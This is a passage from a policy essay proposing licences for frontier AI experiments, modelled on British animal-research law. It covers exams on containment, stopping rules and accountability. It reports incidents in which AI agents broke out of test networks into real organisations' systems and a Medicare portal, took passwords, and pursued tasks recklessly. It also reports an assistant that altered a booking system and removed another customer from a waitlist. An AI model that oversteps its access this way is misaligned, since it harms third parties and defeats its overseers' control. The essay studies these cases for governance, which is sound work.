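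The government took almost five years to answer. In a letter of March 2025, the Home Office's Animals in Science Regulation Policy Unit (2025) apologised for the delay and broadly agreed that someone at the laboratory should examine the case for each substance. It pointed out that applicants for broad licences already have to explain how they will accept or reject work. *Non-human primates used in service licences*, a letter from the responsible minister (Hanson, 2026), accepted all 12 recommendations of the later report on monkeys on the government's behalf, but some of the changes will take until the end of 2027. If an AI regulator took this long to correct its forms, they would ask about obsolete systems.

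The agent programme needs a broad licence even more than a drug-testing laboratory does, and its review leaves more unexamined. A drug tester knows the procedure in advance and lacks only the name of the substance, but the AI laboratory does not know the procedures either, because the agents will invent them.

Study plans like those used in animal laboratories could fill part of the gap. NC3Rs wants the Home Office to promote them and set their minimum contents. In the agent programme, the project licence would set the limits on compute, access and capability for the whole six months. Twice a week, a researcher would sign a plan for the next batch of about 190 experimental runs, and someone outside the research team would check that the plan stayed within those limits. The regulator would read a sample of the plans afterwards. If the agents proposed a new kind of experiment, such as training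 a model to deceive its monitors, the laboratory would need an amendment to the licence.

Under a broad project licence, the regulator would rely heavily on the company's own reviewers. The Animals in Science Committee accepts the same reliance in wanting ethical review bodies inside laboratories to assess each substance separately. This is a reasonable compromise for AI if inspectors can see every plan and the internal reviewers can stop a batch. Without those two powers, a broad project licence would add little to a laboratory licence.

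### The First Amendment

In the United States, a company or university might challenge a project licence under the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech. A prior restraint, which blocks speech before anyone has heard it, is especially hard to defend.

The challengers would probably cite the 1990s case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who developed an encryption program called Snuffle. American arms export rules required a licence for it, and Bernstein argued that the rules prevented him from teaching his method, discussing it at conferences or publishing it. A federal district court agreed that software could be speech.

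AI researchers also express their ideas in code, and Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build models. They add that courts have broadly protected academic freedom. A harm-benefit analysis would give the challengers another argument, since an official could refuse permission partly because he or she considered the research not valuable enough.

The government would reply that it was licensing conduct. Bernstein wanted to explain a method to other people, whereas the laboratory wants to run 200 agents on 64 chips. Mark and Scher read the appeal ruling in Bernstein's case to mean that code read only by machines is not protected expression, and they think model weights probably aren't either. But the case set no binding precedent, and the status of software remains unsettled.

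Even if judges decided that building a model is speech, Mark and Scher expect an approval system to survive, because its procedures would protect applicants from arbitrary refusals. They favour such systems, so their confidence deserves some caution. A licensing law would be easier to defend if it had precise safety criteria, short deadlines and a quick route to a court. Reviews that could restart every eight weeks would make it more vulnerable to legal challenge.

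Controls on publication would face a much harder legal test. Mark and Scher also consider a proposal to classify AI research as secret, as the Atomic Energy Act does with sensitive nuclear research. They regard this as a classic prior restraint, presumed unconstitutional unless the government can show that the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. If the agents found a way to halve the compute needed for training, the project licence could probably require the laboratory to stop work and tell the regulator, but a condition forbidding the researchers to publish the method would be far more likely to fail in court.

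## Licensing the researcher and what the certificate would cover

A project licence can bar 200 agents from the internet, but somebody at the laboratory still has to close every route to it. If that person leaves one open by mistake, the agents get access the regulator refused them. A personal licence would require the people who do this work to prove they can do it. The law has to specify who must take the exam before anyone can design it.

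### Titles, qualifications and functions

The easiest rule to write would attach the licence to a job title. Canada has tried this with software. NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur report in *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* that every province and territory reserves the title of software engineer, but each regulates the work in its own way. Engineers Canada, which represents the regulators, has found software engineering hard to regulate because it overlaps with ordinary software development. An AI company could avoid a title rule by renaming its jobs, and several already call both researchers and engineers "member of technical staff".

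A company cannot rename a degree, but degrees are a poor measure of whether someone can do the work. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, observed that AI developers come from varied disciplines with different histories and obligations. A rule requiring a computer science degree would exclude a physicist who has run contained tests for years and admit a graduate who has never run one.

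The law can instead define AI professionals by what they do, as the barrister Jacob Turner and Tristan Goodman, an AI policy specialist, proposed in the Law Gazette in late 2023. They borrowed the idea from British financial regulation, which covers people by function because titles in the industry vary and roles keep changing. Their definition covers anyone who "develops AI systems in the course of business", meaning anyone paid to do so, including the staff of a non-profit company.

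Turner and Goodman were thinking partly of systems that diagnose cancers, decide on benefits applications or identify criminals, and a broad definition suits those. For frontier AI the definition is both too broad and too narrow, because it covers a programmer paid to improve a spam filter but leaves out a volunteer who strips the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model at home.

In *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes that legislators require a licence to build AI and let a body of AI engineers define "building AI". Sharma prefers this to a fixed legal definition because the boundary will change, as it has in medicine, where nurse practitioners now do work that only doctors used to do. The drawback is that established engineers would decide who may compete with them, and Sharma concedes that professions can put up protectionist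 barriers. A later version of the proposal (Sharma, 2025) ties the licence to commercial AI products, so it would not cover even a dangerous experiment if nobody intended to turn it into a product.

NiFhaolain and colleagues would license far fewer people. A new statutory professional, whom they call an AI Architect, would have to sign off certain AI systems. The architect would look for human rights problems in each system's purpose, check how the developers handled the data, and certify the model before anyone deployed it. Everyone else on the team could work without a licence.

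A signature is a good safeguard for a design that stays the same afterwards, but experiments with agents change. Hours after the architect has signed, a tired engineer may give the agents an extra tool or restart them on the wrong network.

British law requires a personal licence for anyone who carries out regulated procedures on animals, whatever their pay, title or degree. Under *The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 Amendment Regulations 2012*, this licence allows its holder "personally to apply regulated procedures of specified descriptions". A technician who gives the injections needs a personal licence, but a professor who only designs the experiment does not.

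### Four people at one laboratory

Suppose a laboratory wants to test whether agents using an unreleased model can break into computers on a closed network. A research lead designs the test but never touches the machines. An evaluation engineer starts the agents and gives them their tools. An infrastructure engineer builds the closed network. A doctoral student visiting for the summer, whom the company does not pay, runs a variation of the test.

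| Person | Turner and Goodman | Sharma | NiFhaolain and colleagues | Animal rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research lead | Licence | Licence, if the work is for a commercial product | Licence only if the lead signs off the system | No personal licence, but must hold the project licence |
| Evaluation engineer | Unclear, because testing may not count as developing | The engineers' body decides | No licence | Licence |
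| Infrastructure engineer | Unclear | The engineers' body decides | No licence | Probably no licence |
| Visiting student | No licence, because unpaid | The engineers' body decides; no licence for purely academic work | No licence | Licence, with supervision |

Only the animal rule clearly covers both the evaluation engineer and the student, the two people who start the agents. The rule also provides for newcomers. Under the Home Office's *Guidance for training and continuous professional development* (2023), a licensed researcher who moves to a new establishment should expect it to reassess their competence before they start. Someone who only wants to attend a practical course can get a special category of licence.

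The research lead would also need training. Applicants for an animal project licence normally take the same courses in law, ethics and handling as their staff, and then further courses in designing experiments. The same arrangement would be useful in AI, because a lead who has closed off a network by hand can better judge whether two engineers can do it in an afternoon.

The animal rule works least well for the infrastructure engineer. Preparing a cage is not a regulated procedure, so by analogy preparing a network would not be one either. The exemption does little harm in animal research, partly because the Home Office requires the people who look after the animals to pass the same modules as holders of the most basic personal licence. In AI, the network may be all that protects outsiders from the experiment, so the law should treat building it as part of the experiment. The conditions of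 an animal licence let unlicensed assistants do only tasks that need no technical knowledge or skill, and this test could also be used for the remaining AI staff. Under it, an unlicensed assistant could book time on the machines but not change a firewall.

An AI version of the rule could therefore require a personal licence for anyone who starts a licensable experiment, changes it while it is running, or builds or alters its containment. An AI agent could not hold a licence, so a licensed person would have to be responsible for any of these things it did.

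### What animal researchers learn

The Home Office sets the syllabus for animal researchers as a series of modules and lists what a trainee must be able to do at the end of each. Anyone who wants a basic personal licence has to cover four subjects:

- the law, including when a procedure becomes a regulated one and who has primary responsibility for the animal;
- ethics, including the three Rs and the different views that people hold about animal research;
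- the species, including its biology, its care, the signs that it is in pain and the point at which an experiment must stop;
- killing, because someone who can kill an animal quickly and humanely must be available at all times.

The species and killing modules have practical parts. A trainee must, for example, pick up and restrain an animal and return it to its cage without distressing it. Someone who has trained on mice must retake the species modules before working with pigs.

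Further modules cover techniques. Category A of the licence is the basic level, category B adds anaesthesia for minor procedures, and category C adds surgery. Category D covers drugs that paralyse the muscles, which are especially risky because a paralysed animal cannot show that it is in pain. Applicants for category D must already hold the first three and need extra training and experience. Licence holders can add one technique at a time. At the University of Oxford, someone adding surgery or a new species attends only the training for that addition.

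The courses are short. The Royal Veterinary College's *Home Office Licensee Training* covers the whole programme, including surgery, in three days, with 45 minutes for law and ethics. The Home Office describes the theory module on species as the minimum someone needs to begin work under supervision.

Researchers do most of their learning under supervision after they get the licence. The establishment decides when they are ready to work alone, and this decision is separate from the decision to license them. Anyone who has not used a technique or worked with a species for five years must retrain before going back to it.

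Training providers run the courses, and the government does not teach or examine anyone itself. Independent accreditation bodies approve each course for up to five years and check it again about halfway through. The Home Office reviews the accreditation bodies and can stop accepting courses that repeatedly fall short. An AI regulator could use the same arrangement and so avoid employing teachers with rare and expensive skills.

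### A syllabus for AI

No AI regulator appears to have a syllabus of this kind. The version below follows the animal modules and takes its contents from the conditions that laboratory and project licences would impose.

| Subject | Nearest animal training | What the candidate would have to do | Agreed standard today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal limits | Law | Sort planned experiments into those that need a licence and those that don't, and find where a plan exceeds its project licence | Partly: some AI laws are in force, but the licensing law would have to supply the rest |
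| Isolating a test environment | Handling and restraint | Find every way out of a test network before starting the agents | Partly: for ordinary network security, but not for agents that look for a way out |
| Access rights | Technique modules | Give an agent only the files, tools and passwords that its task needs | Mostly: this is long-established security practice |
| Stopping rules | Humane endpoints and killing | Notice that an experiment has reached its limit, stop every copy of the agent and preserve the logs | No |
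| Incident reporting | Law | Decide which of several events to report, and write the report before the deadline | Partly: some laws set deadlines, but definitions differ |
| Handling dangerous results | No close equivalent | Decide who may see a dangerous finding, where to store it and whom to warn | No, except for ordinary software flaws |

The last column gives a judgement about each subject, but evidence from a neighbouring field supports its general pattern. For *Going pro?*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people about AI assurance, the work of checking whether AI systems and their developers deserve trust. The interviewees wanted an authoritative set of standards and said that no universally accepted one existed. Parts of such a set do exist, such as the European telecommunications standards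 body's specification of good cybersecurity practice for AI systems.

Access rights are the easiest subject to teach. Security engineers have long followed the principle of "least privilege", giving each user or program only the access it needs. Any examiner would recognise the mistake if a candidate let an agent use an administrator's password just to read one folder.

Isolation also starts from familiar methods. A normal program stays inside a poorly sealed network unless someone attacks it, but an agent may look for a way out itself, as OpenAI's agents did before they reached Hugging Face. An examiner could set up a small network with five hidden exits, such as a forgotten password or an update server that can reach the internet, and give the candidate two hours to find them.

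Stopping rules need more new work. Animal researchers learn to recognise a suffering mouse by signs in its posture and behaviour that vets have long known, but nobody has an equally well-tested list of signs that an agent is about to get round its controls. The exam could still test whether a candidate can carry out a rule that the project licence has already set. For instance, the candidate might have to stop 20 agents, including any that have started copies of themselves, within a minute of the first forbidden connection and without deleting the evidence.

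Dangerous results have no good parallel in animal research, where the harm ends with the animal. An AI experiment can leave behind a model without safeguards, or a description of a method that would help an attacker. Security researchers who find a flaw in software customarily tell the maker privately and allow time for a repair before publishing. This custom doesn't work well for a dangerous ability that turns up in many companies' models at once, or in an open-weight model that nobody can recall.

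The table has no row for ethics, although animal researchers have to study it. Mittelstadt counted at least 84 initiatives that had published ethical principles for AI, and argued that commitments to "fair" AI or "human dignity" are too vague to tell a developer what to do. An exam on such principles would reward candidates for remembering the right words. The most useful part of the animal ethics module is learning to apply the three Rs, and AI candidates could practise the equivalent by finding a safer alternative to a planned experiment.

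The technique modules could follow the animal categories. A basic licence might allow its holder to put written questions to an unreleased model that has no tools. Further modules would cover running agents on a closed network and training a model in ways that might weaken its safeguards. The most demanding would cover agents with live internet access, and only people who already held the other modules could take it. One interviewee in *Going pro?* said that methods for evaluating agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If that is even roughly right, a single certificate in "AI safety testing" would be little evidence that its holder could test a particular kind of system.

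Splitting the syllabus this way also means nobody has to know everything. Groves and colleagues found general agreement that assurance works best when specialists with different skills form a team. In the hacking test, the infrastructure engineer would need the module on isolation in depth, the evaluation engineer would need the modules on running and stopping agents, and both would need to know the law.

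### The software engineering licence

The United States has already tried to license people who write software, and the attempt mostly failed. In June 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers. It used its existing system for professional engineers, which was designed for work on bridges, power plants and chemical works.

The ACM, a large professional society for computing, opposed licensing software engineers. John Knight and Nancy Leveson chaired an ACM task force that considered licences for people who write safety-critical software, meaning software whose failure could cause unacceptable losses. In *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002), they explained the task force's unanimous conclusion that licensing these people as professional engineers would be neither practical nor effective.

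Some of its objections were about details of the American system. Candidates had to pass an eight-hour general exam with questions on chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, and studying these would take time away from studying computing. They also needed a separate licence for each state where they practised, although a software project might involve people in many states.

Other objections apply to AI more directly:

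- Nobody had agreed on a comprehensive body of knowledge for safety-critical software. A committee that was writing down the essentials of software engineering had deliberately left this part out.
- Examiners typically took three years to update an exam, and most states granted licences for life.
- The exams had become entirely multiple choice after candidates brought legal challenges over questions that needed subjective marking. The task force doubted that anyone could test skill in safety-critical software that way.
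- The pass mark represented minimal competence, because a stricter exam would exclude too many people from a profession that was short of them.
- So many kinds of people contribute to software that it was unclear who should need a licence. Knight and Leveson asked whether someone who uses a spreadsheet or designs a website is practising software engineering.

The task force also pointed out that nearly every state exempts engineers who work for a company. The exemption would have covered almost everyone who writes safety-critical software. In fields that require a licence, such as road design, often only the person who authorises the final design needs one.

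*A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, by two professors there, reported that four years of licensing in Texas had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". The professors had been sceptical from the start, so they were not neutral, but they gave concrete evidence. No student had asked them about licensing, and graduates working at Texas software companies told them that it was basically invisible there. The only effect at Rice was that the professors had renamed their "software engineering" course "software construction", hoping to stay out of the regulator's way.

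Supporters thought a proper exam would help. Texas had stopped licensing software engineers on experience alone in 2006, and candidates then had to pass an exam in another branch of engineering. According to *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), the society and its partners developed a dedicated exam, first offered in 2013. In April 2017, it had only 15 first-time takers, compared with 317 for the chemical engineering exam.

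The examining council, NCEES, reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. When it reviewed this one in January 2018, 81 candidates had taken it in five sittings, and 19 people registered for the next. The board decided in February to end the exam after April 2019.

Tim Miller, the council's director of exam services, explained to NSPE that if state boards are not regulating the profession, "it's tough to get people to take the exam."

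### How well the objections carry over

We can infer little about a compulsory licence from the lack of candidates. Most American software engineers could ignore the exam because they worked for companies that did not ask for it. British animal law does not exempt company employees, so a drug company's scientist needs a personal licence just as a university's does. An AI law that exempted company employees would repeat the American mistake, because most frontier research happens in companies.

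The missing body of knowledge is a much better objection. Safety-critical software had this problem in 2002, and Groves and colleagues found a similar one in AI assurance in 2025. Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine suggests why it lasts. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, and they have centuries of professional history, tested ways to turn principles into practice, and institutions that discipline them. AI developers had none of these to the same degree. They may also never learn the effects of their decisions, whereas a doctor often sees the result.

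A narrow certificate avoids part of this difficulty. In most states, the American Professional Engineer licence leaves its holders to judge which kinds of engineering they are competent to do. A licence to run tests with agents on a closed network would certify much less. Examiners would not need to agree on what makes a good AI developer, only on whether the candidate found the ways out of the network and stopped the agents. They could also see the results during the exam, unlike the distant social effects that concerned Mittelstadt.

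The same exam would avoid the need for multiple choice, a format examiners adopted because every question had to have a demonstrably correct answer. This exam would also have such answers, because examiners would know whether an exit had been planted and could check the log to see whether an agent made a connection after the candidate tried to stop it. Judging whether someone handled a dangerous result sensibly would remain subjective, so that part might belong in supervised practice.

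Renewal can partly keep the certificate up to date. A five-year review is reasonable for injections in mice, but far too slow for work with AI agents, given how fast their share of Anthropic's research grew in 2026. The legal part of the certificate could last several years. Technique modules might expire after one year, or sooner if the regulator announced that a new kind of agent had made an old containment method unsafe. The exam would then need permanent staff to keep adding new escape routes, because after three years without an update it would mostly test whether candidates could contain obsolete agents.

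Sharma responds to the lack of standards by arguing that every profession begins with rough ones. Medicine and law started with minimum rules against the worst practices, and detailed codes came later. Another legal scholar, Bryan Choi, doubts that a professional standard of care suits AI engineers, because their field is young and lacks consensus. Sharma replies that young fields need a profession most, because it would force them to mature.

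Rough standards can also do harm, and the people interviewed for *Going pro?* were divided about them. Some welcomed even imperfect standards as a start. Others feared that companies would comply only superficially and that the whole field would lose credibility. Their main example was ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. One auditor complained that a company could meet some of its criteria by doing "the littlest amount" or "an enormous amount".

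ISO 42001 has this weakness because it often requires only that a process exist. A rough standard that measures results is safer. An exam with five hidden exits is crude, since real agents may find a kind the examiners never thought of, but a candidate who misses three of the five should not yet work alone. The bigger danger is that people who pass will think they can contain any agent.

In *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier saw the appeal of Sharma's plan but said he had never thought the idea feasible and was still not sure it was. The plan would create a whole profession, with university requirements, a code of conduct, tribunals and malpractice suits. A certificate for a handful of experimental techniques is a much smaller undertaking and could begin without most of these.

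Supervision is harder to copy from animal research than the exam. A student learning to inject a mouse has a supervisor who has done it hundreds of times. When a laboratory tests a new kind of agent, nobody has done it before, and the most senior person may have only a few weeks' more experience than the newest. The laboratory could at least require two licensed people for the first runs of any new technique, and have them write notes for the next trainee on what surprised them.

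### Steps towards a profession

Britain has started to discuss professional status for AI workers, though not for frontier researchers in particular. In 2025, BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, published *Trustworthy Technology*, a report on the subject based on a nationally representative YouGov survey of more than 2,000 UK adults. *AI professionals should be professionally registered reveals new BCS report* (BCS and the Engineering Council, 2025) gives the same main results.

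| Statement | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| IT professionals whose systems affect the public should have to join a public register and follow an independent code of conduct | 85% |
| IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should register and meet independent standards of competence and ethics | 82% |
| Would trust an IT professional more if they were on a public register and accountable to a code | 75% |
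| An independent body, such as BCS, should uphold ethical and technical standards | 50% |

The public evidently likes the idea, but BCS registers IT professionals and would gain from a requirement to register. The published statements do not mention cost or delay, and they concern a different group of people. BCS's examples of high-impact work are automated decisions and the handling of sensitive personal data, and someone who tests agents on a closed network may work on neither.

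BCS recommends making registration a condition of every technology job in the public sector, including jobs with contractors. For those jobs, registration would work much like a licence. NiFhaolain and colleagues suggest a similar start for their AI Architect, with a requirement that applies first to systems the government buys. Procurement rules are quick to introduce and need no new criminal offence. However, they would apply to a frontier company only through its public contracts, and its most dangerous experiments may not be done for any customer.

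An adviser to a California technology policy group mentioned Sharma's plan at a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*. None of the main frontier AI bills now before Congress appears to have adopted it.

Voluntary certificates already exist for people who check AI systems. Groves and colleagues list several organisations that train and certify AI auditors, and an association of privacy professionals that offers a certificate in AI governance. They recommend separate tracks for different specialisms, much like the animal modules. They also warn that certificates go out of date quickly and that experienced people may not bother with them, in which case holding one could come to suggest that someone is a beginner.

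A compulsory licence would remove that stigma, but nobody would have one on the first day. If the law took effect at once, every licensable experiment would stop, including the safety tests. If it admitted everyone with experience, as Texas did until 2006, the people running the riskiest experiments would be the last to take the exam. The regulator could give experienced staff a provisional licence for six months and make those who work with internet-connected agents take the exam first.

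A licensing scheme would also have to choose who runs the exam. Nearly all the interviewees in *Going pro?* thought some form of certification would be useful, but they disagreed on who should provide it, and many proposed their own organisation.

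## Who answers when an experiment goes wrong

An engineer can pass every exam in containment and still leave a network connection open. If AI agents then get out and damage another company's computers, it may turn out that stopping them was nobody's job. An accountability gap exists when harm occurs and no identifiable person or body had the duty to prevent it, the knowledge to foresee it and the power to stop it.

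The same person or body needs knowledge of the problem, the power to stop the experiment, and a duty to check for such problems. An engineer may notice an open connection but be unable to halt the test, while the director who could halt it never hears about the connection. If no rule requires anyone to check the connections, both can truthfully say that checking was not their job.

AI development is prone to gaps in responsibility. Mittelstadt observed that often no single person fully understands an AI system, and that investigators can rarely trace a problem to one team member or one action. A network of people therefore has to share the responsibility, and each of them can assume that someone else is dealing with it.

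Three licences could close these gaps, because each holder accepts duties before the work begins, but they could also open new ones. After an escape, the researcher might say she followed the approved plan, the project leader might say he relied on the laboratory's network, and the laboratory might say it relied on the researcher's training.

### Whom the animal regulator holds responsible

In 2024 the animal regulator issued 177 remedies, its term for everything from an inspector's advice to the loss of a licence. Its annual report labels the breakdown by licence holder as percentages, but the figures add up to 177, so they must be counts.

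| Who received the remedy | Remedies in 2024 | Licences in force | Remedies per 100 licences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal licence holders | 68 | 13,311 | 0.5 |
| Establishments | 61 | 134 | 46 |
| Project licence holders | 44 | 2,315 | 1.9 |
| People without a licence | 4 | None | Not applicable |

Individual researchers received the most remedies in total, but any one researcher was very unlikely to receive one. Establishments received nearly one remedy for every two licences they held, partly because an establishment answers for a whole site.

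The Animals in Science Regulation Unit also summarises each of the 146 cases and lists the rules broken. Of the 54 cases of inadequate care, 43 involved a breach of a condition of the establishment licence. Typical examples are a faulty boiler, a leaking water valve and a fish tank with no air supply. Of the 68 cases in which someone departed from a project licence, only four involved a breach of an establishment condition. The institution is therefore mostly held responsible for the animals' surroundings, while the scientists mostly answer for the experiment.

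Responsibility often overlaps. In 19 of those 68 cases, the regulator cited conditions from more than one type of licence. For example, when researchers gave 36 mice more doses of a drug than the project allowed, the regulator cited one condition of the project licence and another of the personal licence. Each holder had broken a separate rule, so neither could avoid responsibility by blaming the other. An AI law should also give licence holders separate duties. If the project leader has to make sure that the network is closed and the engineer has to check it before starting, one person's failure does not excuse the other's.

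Which licence has been breached still depends on the facts of each case. When a mouse was trapped by its tail, the regulator treated it as a breach of a personal licence in two cases and gave advice, but in four others it cited the establishment's licence and sent a formal reprimand. The summaries do not explain the difference, which may have depended on who last closed the cage. The equivalent evidence for an AI experiment would be a reliable record of who last changed the network.

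The regulator can also send a letter of censure to someone without a licence who contributed significantly to a breach. This power would be useful in AI, where a contractor or a data centre technician could cause an escape without starting an experiment.

### The Imperial College inquiry

Three licences do not guarantee that an institution will meet its responsibilities. In 2013 an animal rights group published the results of an undercover investigation at Imperial College London, which worked under all three. The college commissioned an independent inquiry, led by the geneticist Steve Brown, into how it ran its animal research.

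The inquiry reported in December 2013 and traced the main weaknesses to the institution. It found the college's leadership, management, training, supervision and ethical review inadequate to support high standards of animal welfare. No single researcher could have corrected these faults, and disciplining a technician for mishandling an animal would have left the poor supervision in place.

The case supports holding the laboratory responsible as well as its staff. It also shows that licences do not guarantee good practice, because the weaknesses persisted under a system that required the college to supervise and train its researchers. The inquiry came only in response to an undercover investigation.

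### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

In July 2026 Anthropic searched its records for incidents like OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on its review of 141,006 test runs. Its models were supposed to break into fictional companies on a closed network, but in three of the tests they reached the internet and entered the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, a model obtained passwords and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

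An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of what it called a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither firm knew the connection was open until late July. Either could have found out by checking it beforehand or by watching the tests as they ran. In August Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

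This is close to a textbook accountability gap. Although both companies had the power to check the network, neither had the knowledge. It is unclear from the published account who was responsible for checking.

A project licence alone would probably not have prevented the incidents. The application would have promised a closed network, which was a sound plan that a reviewer would have had good reason to approve. The fault lay in the difference between that plan and the network Irregular built. But the licence would have made a named project leader at Anthropic responsible for making sure the network matched the plan.

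The laboratory licence is harder to apply, because the faulty network was at another company, Irregular. Irregular would very probably have needed no licence under a law that covered only developers spending more than $1 billion a year. In animal research, a contract laboratory of any size holds its own establishment licence. The same rule for AI would have made Irregular's premises subject to inspection and required the engineer who built the network to hold a personal licence.

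Anthropic has since moved some way towards this by private agreement. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Testers should verify before each evaluation that the environment is closed, state which systems the model may attack, and monitor the test continuously so that they can stop it. The company admitted that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. These duties are sensible, but testers owe them to Anthropic as a customer. A licence would let a regulator enforce them even if both companies preferred to overlook a breach.

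In July Anthropic regarded the incidents as mainly an operational failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It now thought the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their task recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of one incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

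Each explanation makes different people accountable. Those who built and checked the network are responsible for an open connection, while those who trained the model are responsible if it is reckless, though they may have had no part in the test. Anthropic looked for the cause in the model's training and found no single one. The testers could therefore argue, with some justification, that a well-behaved model would have stopped, and the trainers could argue, also with some justification, that a closed network would have contained it.

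The law can avoid this standoff by recognising more than one cause. The testers had to assume that the model might misbehave, because the test was meant to find out what it would do, so its reckless behaviour does not excuse the open connection. The trainers still have to investigate that behaviour despite the open connection, and the project licence for the training run could make its holder responsible for doing so.

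### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website exposed a different gap. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to Parliament. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one public body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

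OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for public tip-offs. The agency did not notice the message until the next afternoon. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

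The delay therefore has two parts. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the breach for the first 54 days, and the company then knew for 29 days without telling the victim. A 72-hour reporting deadline, like the one for animal projects, would have dealt with the second part if it ran from discovery, since it would have expired by 15 August. It would not have shortened the first part, and it would never have begun to run for a company that never reviewed its records. The licence would also need a duty to check the records of agents with internet access, perhaps within a day of each run.

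A licence would also have specified where to send the report. Animal researchers report to the regulator, whose staff expect such reports. An AI regulator would also need a duty to warn the victim quickly, even if the victim is in another country. The regulator that licensed OpenAI would presumably be American, so Australia would depend on it to pass the warning on.

It is less certain that the work would have needed a licence. Researching medical spending sounds harmless, and nobody appears to have planned a hacking test. If the law covered only experiments with an obviously dangerous purpose, this agent would have had no licensed supervisor. The work would have needed a licence only if giving internal agents live internet access were itself a licensable activity.

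The table shows how each case might have gone under three licences, assuming an AI regulator could impose the same sanctions as the animal regulator.

| Question | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's Medicare breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who would have approved the work? | The regulator, on an application from a project leader at Anthropic | The regulator, if the law covered internal agents with internet access; otherwise only OpenAI |
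| Who would answer for the set-up? | The licensed engineer at Irregular, and the project leader who relied on the network | The licensed person who set the agent's access, and the project leader |
| Who would have to report, and when? | The project leader, within 72 hours of discovery on 24 July | The project leader, within 72 hours of discovery, which was no later than 12 August |
| What might happen to individuals? | Advice or retraining, if the mistake was honest | A formal letter to the project leader if they knew of the breach and did not report it |
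| What might happen to the company? | Notices requiring both firms to check the network before every run | A notice requiring prompt reviews and reports, with suspension if OpenAI did not comply |

Anthropic told Irregular and two of the three affected organisations on 27 July, three days after it identified the incidents, and was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. This would roughly have met the deadline. Neither of the two organisations had noticed the intrusions, so they might never have known about them without Anthropic's review.

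OpenAI eventually answered for the Medicare breach. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). An executive can apologise and promise changes, but lawmakers also need to hear from whoever decided what the agent could access, and a project licence would identify that person.

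### Australia's response

Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviewed the case. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found that the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure were inadequate. It recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. It also found that the government had good procedures for malicious cyberattacks, but they were not designed for this kind of incident, so officials were slow to consider its wider implications.

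The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the recommendations include options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Under Britain's existing offence of this type, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The prosecutor does not have to show that a director knew about the bribe.

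Applying a failure-to-prevent offence to AI companies would help in one respect, because the company would have a duty even when nobody could identify the employee at fault. But the British offence of failing to prevent bribery depends on a person having committed bribery. An AI agent cannot commit a crime, and the employee who launched it may have intended nothing wrong. Legislators would have to define the offence by what the agent did, such as entering a system without permission, and let the company defend itself by proving that its precautions were adequate.

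This would close much of the gap without any personal or project licences, but it would apply only after the harm had occurred. A company would learn whether its precautions were adequate when a court ruled on them, whereas a licence would specify at least some of them beforehand.

### When an AI agent does the work

In animal research, the person who performs a procedure needs the personal licence. That rule does not work for an AI agent, because a person gives it a task and the agent chooses the steps.

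A minor Australian case shows the difficulty. ASD (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, describes a report about an AI assistant that someone used to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The user wanted a place in a class but had not explicitly approved either step.

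The gym-goer had little reason to expect what the assistant did, so holding them responsible for all of it seems harsh, but holding nobody responsible is unfair to the customer who lost a place. A professional who launches agents in a laboratory has less excuse than the gym-goer, because their training would have taught them that agents look for shortcuts, though even an expert cannot predict every step.

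A reasonable rule would divide responsibility according to what each party controls. The person who launches the agent would answer for the task, tools and passwords they gave it, and for checking that the containment worked. The project licence holder would answer for whether the experiment stayed within its approved limits and had enough supervision. The laboratory would answer for the network, the monitoring and the means of stopping the agent, as well as for any harm that nobody else had a duty to prevent.

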